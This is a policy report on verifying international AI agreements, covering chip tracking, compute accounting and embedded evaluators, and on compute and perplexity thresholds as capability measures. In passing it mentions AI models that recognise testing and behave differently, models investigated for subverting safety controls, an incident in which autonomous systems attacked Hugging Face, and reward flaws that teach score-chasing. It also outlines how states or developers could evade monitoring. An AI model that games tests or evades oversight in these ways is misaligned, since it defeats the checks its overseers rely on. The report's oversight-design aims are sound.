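Nelson gives technology more of the blame because she thinks innovation is outpacing control lists. She argues that many new technologies are digital, so someone can email a design file for a centrifuge part across a border. As such files spread, more countries can keep the ability to build weapons without visibly building any. BISI's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* similarly argues that a software update can change what a weapon already in service does without visibly changing the hardware.

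The argument is strongest for software and design files, because inspectors have no silo or factory to look at. It explains less well why lists fell behind in the past. One of Nelson's examples is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports. Countries formed the group after India's first nuclear test in 1974, but it updated its list for dual-use technology only in the early 1990s, after Iran had exploited the gaps. The Novichoks stayed off the chemical schedules for decades, though the agents hardly changed.

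Faster innovation does make the same political delay more damaging. Suppose governments take 25 years to repair a rule, a typical delay in the table. If the capability of each counted unit doubles every 25 years, the limit allows twice the intended capability by then. If capability doubles every five years, the limit allows 32 times as much.

### Agreements that have lasted

These comparisons rest on a few cases that are well known because something went wrong. Even if governments knew about the technology in every failure, this would not show that ignoring a known technology leads to failure, because they may also have ignored known technologies that never mattered. Testing this would require a sample that included successes. Wan and colleagues did not record whether new weapons had made the rules in their 128 agreements obsolete. Vaynman and Volpe tried to avoid selection bias by studying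 all 24 weapon technologies that met their definition, in 29 episodes. But only two episodes fell into their easiest category, and the outcome studied was again whether states could agree.

Researchers have no accepted measure of when technology has overtaken an agreement. Miars and colleagues give their highest verification scores to START I, New START and the INF Treaty, yet two of the three had disputes over new weapons. American archives are also more open than Soviet ones, so historians can more easily document that the United States wanted to keep a gap in an agreement than that the Soviet Union did.

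Several agreements have held up well against new technology. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 keeps military bases off the continent, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans them on the ocean floor. All three prohibit something in a particular place, so a better weapon is as illegal there as an old one. The protocol on blinding lasers also covers newer weapons, because it defines what it bans by purpose. None of these agreements permits a fixed number of weapons that could later become more powerful.

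Strong verification does not explain the success of the Antarctic and Seabed treaties. Miars and colleagues give the Antarctic Treaty 17 points out of 100 and the Seabed Treaty 14, compared with 59 for START I. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. A weapon is also easier to ban before armed forces depend on it. These agreements may have lasted partly because few governments had much reason to try to get around them.

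The INF Treaty is a harder test, because both countries had already deployed the missiles it banned. It allowed none of them, so neither country could have got around the ban by putting more warheads on each missile, and a single banned missile was evidence of a violation. The ban held for three decades, until the United States withdrew over a Russian missile that it said the treaty plainly prohibited.

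## What AI verification can observe today

An agreement to limit AI would probably permit most development and restrict only part of it, so verifiers would need something to count. The most detailed proposals start with computer chips. Companies train a large AI model by running arithmetic operations on thousands of specialised chips, usually in big data centres, for weeks or months. The total number of operations is the model's training compute. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model, which engineers call inference. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, but they cannot see what the chips are calculating.

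Two reports survey ways to verify international agreements on AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) start with three things a government might want to know and look for tools that could reveal each. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) start with six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Both assume that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat.

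Governments have not yet agreed on any limits for these tools to check. The arrangements operating in late 2026 are voluntary ones between American AI companies and outside evaluators.

### What verifiers would need to know

A rule might cap the training compute of new models. It might instead require developers to test each powerful model for how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with serious risks before releasing it widely. For either rule, verifiers need to know which models, data and code ran on which chips. Baker and colleagues divide this into four checks:

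- Declared models and their outputs came from the computations that the developer reported.
- Declared models have the properties that the rule requires, such as a certain test result.
- The declared jobs account for all the use of known data centres.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a scattered collection of chips large enough to break the rule.

Before 1991, nuclear inspectors in Iraq were doing the equivalent of the first three checks and largely neglecting the fourth.

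The plan covers only "large-scale" use, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months. They deliberately left out smaller projects so that verification would not intrude on them. If a dangerous model ever needs only a few hundred chips, the plan will not cover it. They also acknowledge that confirming compliance with a technical limit does not show that the limit reduces the danger.

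Scher and Thiergart's three goals are to locate AI chips, confirm that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirm that tests of a model are authentic. They would have preferred a rule tied more directly to safety, but thought the field understood AI safety too poorly to write one. They used training compute as a proxy, and warned that later agreements might have to cover inference or further training after a model's first stage.

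### Locating chips and data centres

A satellite can photograph a large building and the equipment that powers and cools it, but not the chips inside. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers of verification. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could start counting at the factories. Chips also remain countable if their owner spreads a project over many small sites.

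In the simplest method, a state declares its chips, inspectors count them at its data centres, and cameras then show whether any leave. This needs no new technology and could begin immediately if states allowed the inspectors in. It would miss chips that smugglers had diverted before the count or that came from an unmonitored factory.

A chip could also report its own location. Several servers around the world would each send it a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A slow reply can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. But anyone who extracted the key could put it in another machine near the servers and move the real chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart thought chips would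 probably need better protection against tampering before this could work.

Baker and colleagues rely more on intelligence agencies and informants to find hidden sites. The two approaches complement each other because a shortfall in the chip count would give an intelligence agency a reason to look for a hidden site, though it would not show where the site is.

### Accounting for what a cluster computed

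Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check whether the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were available. This resembles nuclear material accountancy, except that inspectors can weigh plutonium again later, while they can check past computation only if someone recorded it.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. Over 90 days they provide 10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours. The operator declares jobs that used 20.5 million, and verifiers confirm them all, which leaves 1.1 million chip-hours unexplained. If a chip can perform 1.5 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, the unexplained time is enough for about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁵ operations, this data centre could not have hidden one in its unexplained time, but seven such data centres could have hidden one by splitting it between them.

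If good engineers could have completed the declared jobs in 15 million chip-hours, the operator may have wasted the other 5.5 million or used them for something else. The amount in doubt is then 6.6 million chip-hours, or 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, almost the whole threshold. Verifiers therefore need to estimate how efficiently a job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

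They propose three kinds of technical evidence for these checks:

- **Features built into the chip** would record traces of what it ran. This could leave the smallest margin of error, but verifiers would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and owners might have to replace insecure chips.
- **Network taps** would copy the data that chips exchange with one another and compare it with the declared job. Some versions would fit existing chips, while the strongest would need redesigned hardware around them.
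- **Analog sensors**, such as power meters, would help estimate how much computing took place. Verifiers would then rerun samples of the declared jobs to see whether the results matched.

Verifiers can reduce the computing needed by rerunning only a random sample of a training run's segments. If an operator has falsified 5 per cent of the segments, and rerunning a false segment always exposes it, checking 60 random segments gives about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one. But a dishonest operator could design code and data to pass the test. Verifiers would also need a cluster that both countries trusted not to leak the model, and nobody had built one when the two reports came out.

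Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone could reliably tell training from other work by power consumption alone if the operator was trying to deceive them. This doubt applies only partly to Baker and colleagues' plan, which makes sensors a full layer of verification but uses their readings mainly to estimate total activity and relies on the reruns to identify what that activity is.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to make large training runs impractical without inspecting any code. Inspectors would let a group of 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but limit the speed of their connection to the outside. Text needs little capacity, since 100,000 words or word fragments a second, at four bytes each, come to 0.4 megabytes a second. Training across several groups requires them to exchange many thousands of updates to the model. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes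 each, one full update is 200 gigabytes and would take nearly six days to send at that speed. The restriction would need only minor changes to existing technology. It would become less effective if engineers learned to train with far smaller or less frequent updates.

Another proposal, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), would attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could take snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips the chip communicates with, and its enclosure might destroy the chip in response to tampering. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed suitable network taps, a category in which they include such devices, among the unsolved problems.

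Baker and colleagues sketched a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but expected that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research advanced substantially. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Relying on access would be quicker than developing the technology, but governments resisted it throughout the nuclear negotiations. Baker and colleagues put more effort into methods that would keep models, data and code secret from inspectors.

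### Checking a model's evaluations

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. A developer could cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses. Scher and Thiergart would run the test in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's secrets. The hardware could confirm that the weights under test matched those in use. Nvidia's chips already offered a version of this in 2024, though perhaps not one secure enough to resist a powerful state.

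Even an authentic test may measure the wrong thing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. By then, the company may have used it internally for months, and some of the most serious risks could arise in that time. Models also sometimes recognise they are being tested, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues that final tests could not have caught the problem behind a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

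The capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. A test score can be uninformative even when secure hardware proves that the model produced it.

### Staff, whistleblowers and intelligence

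The other three layers Baker and colleagues describe are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. All have precedents, and states could use them with little preparation. Intelligence agencies do not need the other side's consent, but they may be unable to share their evidence.

Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblowers to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about a secret training run has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 87 per cent if 200 people know, and about 18 per cent if 20 do. A government can lower these odds by choosing loyal staff and threatening the rest. A developer can lower them by giving more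 of the work to AI systems, so that fewer people need to know.

Baker and colleagues say that any one of their six layers, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself. That is hard to reconcile with their assessment that it is unclear how effective all three personnel-based layers are. The layers are also not completely independent, since network taps and analog sensors would probably both need trusted clusters to analyse their data.

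### Evaluators inside the companies

On 29 September 2026 six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

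The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

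Anthropic already had outside evaluators in its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff were receiving "employee-like" access. The company said it granted this access because it could not publish everything relevant to safety, some of which would help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work with company equipment and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto publication.

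OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their assignments are narrower than a general inspection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception.

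Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If employees who have not been approved in advance contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the pilot did not meet Altman's promise.

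The restrictions matter because unplanned conversations help outsiders discover what they failed to ask about. Apollo did secure the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to learn what it could not examine.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November METR published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It shows what this kind of access can produce. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR analysed about 11 weeks of company data and interviewed employees. METR accepts no payment for such work, although companies give it access to their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data, which included training compute, test scores for unreleased models and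 forecasts for a future one. Satellite images and chip counts could not have supplied most of this information.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the acceleration.

Access also let METR compare the company's public and private statements. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate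 but did not disclose how close that estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even with the full data, METR and Anthropic's researchers remained quite uncertain how to interpret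 much of it.

A rival government could not rely on this as verification. Anthropic invited METR and supplied the data, and METR had no instruments of its own to look for computation the company had not reported. The redactions also reflect the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, where the evidence that would best persuade a competitor is often evidence the competitor could use to its advantage. The White House accord gives neither China nor the United States a right to inspect the other's data centres. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that Washington use its talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures, which would still have to be designed and agreed.

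### What each tool assumes

The ratings of the technical tools below follow the two reports' judgements from 2024 and 2025. The last column gives the change in AI development that would make each tool's main assumption false.

| Tool | Readiness | Main assumption | Change that would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use, but only a supplement | Large projects need large, recognisable sites | Developers spread training over small sites |
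| Chip counts and inspections | Ready if states grant access | Powerful models need special chips from a few factories | Ordinary chips suffice, or an unmonitored supplier appears |
| Location reports from chips | Need more secure chips | Developers use chips that can report | Developers switch to chips without the feature |
| On-chip records | Need years of research | Important work runs on chips with trusted recording features | Developers move the work to other hardware |
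| Power sensors and reruns | Need research and trusted clusters | A forbidden run uses more computation than the accounts can miss | The same capability needs much less compute |
| Network taps | Need research; some could fit existing chips | Large jobs send revealing data between many chips | A few chips can do the job with little communication |
| Bandwidth limits | Need minor hardware changes and inspections | Training needs far more communication than inference | Training works with small, infrequent updates, or more progress comes from inference |
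| Secure evaluations | Basic versions only | Tests of the declared model reveal its dangers | Models behave differently under test, or do harm before the final test |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Ready, but of uncertain value | Many people know what a project is doing | AI systems replace most of the staff |
| National intelligence | In use for other purposes | Projects leave traces in purchases, messages or staff | Projects become smaller and need fewer people |
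| Embedded evaluators and auditors | Evaluators at work in two companies; auditors promised | The important work happens in companies that admit outsiders | Leading work moves to companies or states that refuse |

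## Training compute and its proposed replacements as measures of AI capability

A limit on training compute would restrain AI only while compute predicts what models can do, even if inspectors could measure every training run exactly. Compute has become a weaker predictor since governments first wrote compute thresholds into law, and in late 2026 researchers inside and outside the leading American companies proposed other measures.

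### Why governments chose compute

Developers know roughly how much compute a model will need before they start training it. For a typical language model, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or word fragment) in the training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer has to choose the number of weights and tokens before reserving the chips, so a regulator can require advance notice. In a joint 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and Google DeepMind set out the advantages of using compute as a measure. Companies allocate it before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figures are comparable across organisations.

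Compute also used to be a fairly good guide to capability. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining, the first stage of training, took 90 to 99 per cent of the total compute. More compute meant a larger model trained on more text, which reliably made it more capable.

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, the Biden administration used a threshold of 10²⁶, first in an executive order and then in its AI Diffusion Framework, where it identified "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The Trump administration dropped both the order and the framework. But California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act still use 10²⁶ to decide which models bring safety obligations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an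 article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

The European and state thresholds trigger duties but do not forbid anything. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute this way, as a first filter to select models for notification and testing. It also recommends that regulators update the threshold and add other measures over time. A threshold set too low does less damage as a filter than as a cap, because tests can still clear a harmless model. If the threshold is set too high, however, the filter misses dangerous models that fall below it. An international agreement that banned training runs above a certain size would depend much more on setting the threshold correctly.

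### How a fixed threshold erodes

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. If it rises by a factor of g each year, a capability that once needed C operations needs only C / gᵗ after t years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates g at about six. The table applies this rate, and a slower one of g = 3, to a capability that initially takes 10²⁶ operations. The chip counts assume 90 days of training at 1.5 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per chip-hour.

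| Years later | Operations needed, g = 6 | Chips, g = 6 | Operations needed, g = 3 | Chips, g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 31,000 | 10²⁶ | 31,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,100 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,300 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 860 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,400 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 140 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |

The compute needed for the capability falls below the European threshold after about 15 months at the faster rate and about 25 months at the slower one. By the third year at the faster rate, 140 chips are enough, far fewer than the thousands that Baker and colleagues designed their verification plan to find. After three years at that rate, a developer who obeys a cap of 10²⁶ operations can build a system that would have taken 2.2 × 10²⁸ operations when the cap began.

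The value of g is uncertain and probably isn't a single number. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public methods and public text from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the capability in the table would still need about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in year three.

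But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and some improvements help big runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one design saves a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Small experiments could therefore understate what the leading companies gain. However, gains at small scale may be the relevant ones for a project trying to stay hidden on a few hundred chips.

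The calculation also assumes that everyone knows the improved methods. A company's unpublished discoveries reduce the compute it needs, but they reduce the compute others need only after a leak, a theft or an independent discovery.

Cheaper hardware leaves the number of operations unchanged but lets more people afford them. In an older forecast, CNAS, a Washington think tank, combined both trends and predicted that the cost of training to any given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year.

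As more developers can afford large training runs, a fixed threshold starts to cover too many models. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. A regulator that planned to closely examine a handful of systems would then have more than a hundred, many of them far behind the best. Epoch AI likewise concluded from its own projections that regulators would need either to cope with a large number of models or to raise the threshold over time.

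No single compute threshold can for long both track a particular capability, such as help with making a nerve agent, and cover only the most advanced models. A regulator has to lower the threshold as the capability takes less compute to reach, but has to raise it as the field grows if only the most advanced models are to be covered. Raising it worsens the erosion shown in the table.

### What the sum leaves out

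If better pretraining were the only change, governments could revise the threshold every year or two. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind saw a harder problem in 2025, which was that developers had found other ways to make models more capable. The usual measure of training compute adds the operations used in pretraining to those used in the later stage, post-training, and counts them all equally.

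Compute used for reasoning training improved performance much more than the same amount used for pretraining. In this kind of post-training, a model practises on difficult problems, often through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards it for successful answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 48 per cent of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, and the reasoning model o1 answered 77 per cent at its highest setting. On hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 50 to 95 per cent. By one estimate, the additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and the same amount of extra pretraining would have made almost no difference.

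The claim that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o is a guess, and o1 also used more compute per question, so training does not account for the whole gain. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a Chinese model, gives cleaner evidence. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent during reinforcement learning that increased its total training compute by only 20 per cent over pretraining.

In 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training would soon have made up most of the total. The total would then include most of the compute that mattered, but an operation in reasoning training would still not have the same effect on capability as an operation in pretraining.

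In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", but regulators typically count only the student's own training compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. If a teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ operations and its student 5 × 10²⁴, the teacher would be over the European threshold and the student under it, even if the two were nearly equally capable. This matters less when the same authority already supervises the teacher, because it can ask the developer which models it made from the teacher.

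Developers also train models on text written by other models. Generating such text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The AI Act counts that compute, but Biden's executive order did not. Neither counted compute used for the separate reward models that grade answers during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI researchers gave such graders much of the credit for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

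A model's abilities keep changing after training ends. The same model does better with web search, a programming environment or more time to compute each answer, and none of this adds to training compute. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, turned an existing model into a much stronger programming assistant by connecting it to tools.

Compute can still be useful despite these 2025 figures. The writers expected the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the developers who spent the most on compute, so a threshold could help regulators decide which developers to examine. They doubted that it could measure how capable a model was.

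### Anthropic's disclosure

The leading companies had rarely published how much compute they used. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributes this to fast algorithmic progress.

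机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10²⁶, even if it set no limit on the speed of its own research. Anthropic had been asking since June for the legal threshold to drop to 10²⁵. By the table's arithmetic, that tenfold cut would offset about two years of erosion at g = 3 and a little over one year at g = 6.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, backslashN (2026) called the news "really bad" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. One proposed agreement, Plan A, would publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training needs less hardware than the planners thought, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter added that secret projects would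 be easier, so a pause in development could not last as long.

Vladimir Nesov replied in the same discussion that "most" allows exceptions, which may be the models that matter. He guessed that training Fable, Anthropic's strongest line, took more than 10²⁶ operations. If Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ and newer methods are three times as efficient, a rival using those methods would still need 10²⁶ to match it, and more to match the later Fable 5.2. He guessed that Anthropic's next large training run, which the company has postponed, would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷.

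Nesov's figures are estimates, but his reading fits the wording of the disclosure. If he is right, a compute limit can cover the strongest models for now. But a fixed threshold would soon be outdated, because the gap between 3 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁶ is one year of progress at g = 3 and about seven months at g = 6.

How much this helps a secret project depends on how many chips are outside the inspected companies. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, though it expected their share to grow. Most of the remaining compute runs ordinary services and does not indicate a hidden programme, but inspectors who visited only the best-known laboratories would not see it.

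### Limits on perplexity

Two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring the result of pretraining instead of the compute it uses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI progress comes mainly from training better predictors of text, and that developers should therefore compare how well their models predict text.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Repeating this for every token in a text that the model has not seen, and averaging, gives the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity:

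log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each correct token and N is the number of tokens. A perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-4o scored 0.904, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40 per cent (e to the power −0.904). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, or about 47 per cent, and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732.

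Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking and monitoring models to work less well in that range. He proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", in a passage quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

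This measure has advantages over a compute threshold. Better algorithms lower the loss, so a developer cannot use them to evade the limit in the way the table describes. Unlike ordinary tests, the measure does not run out of difficult questions. Developers can also measure the loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

#### A sudden acceleration

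OpenAI's numbers also show why its scientists want a limit soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to them. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If it kept falling at the newer pace from the November model's level, it would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the older pace, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half.

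Such an extrapolation relies heavily on a few months of data. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. In that case the fall could slow again when the backlog runs out. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the bend was an artefact of measurement. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample of unseen data was small. According to 机器之心, METR also found that improvement in an index of overall capability had sped up much less than the fall in loss, so a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

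#### The objections

Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it doesn't measure what a model learns through reinforcement learning. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
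|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also compares GPT-4o with o3. Anthropic's models fit the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. In the next version, the score rose by a similar amount, but the loss fell by 0.011.

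Kaplan also warns that developers could make the loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers pay for useful answers and never see the loss. A developer who made a model look weak on a broad capability test would have to either sell a weaker product or lie about the result, and auditors would be more likely to notice the lie.

The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of RL training environments, and a mistake in what one of them rewards can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. In automated tests of four recent Claude models, the ones with stronger pretraining behaved better, with misconduct scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan rightly treats this result as preliminary, since the largest model also seemed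 the most aware that it was being tested and may have behaved better because of that. He also concedes that stronger pretraining may let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which is the danger OpenAI had in mind.

Average loss per token can't be compared directly between companies that split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's software produces more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their averages are 0.92 and 0.75. Under a common limit on the raw average, the second company's model would reach the limit first even though it predicts the text no better. OpenAI employees answered that the adjustment is easy. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove most of the difference, but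 the companies would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest that an impartial third party could solve that problem fairly easily. They are more worried about developers gaming the limit. Auditors with access to the training methods and data would probably catch blatant cases, but in others it might be unclear whether a developer had evaded the limit or changed its methods for ordinary reasons.

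Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would go on discovering better algorithms without using them in large pretraining runs. A thief could steal these discoveries, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. Existing base models may also already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then find ways around the limit. They nonetheless support the proposal, because time gained now may be worth more than time lost in a later burst of progress, and because a first standard could be amended. Their case is strongest if the companies do amend the standard.

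Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI speeds up AI research. These would cover more of what matters, but would be harder to turn into a limit that everyone interprets the same way.

### Limits on the share of compute spent on research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the activity that produces better models rather than the models themselves. A company would record every job run on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. In one example, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute, while serving customers takes 51 per cent.

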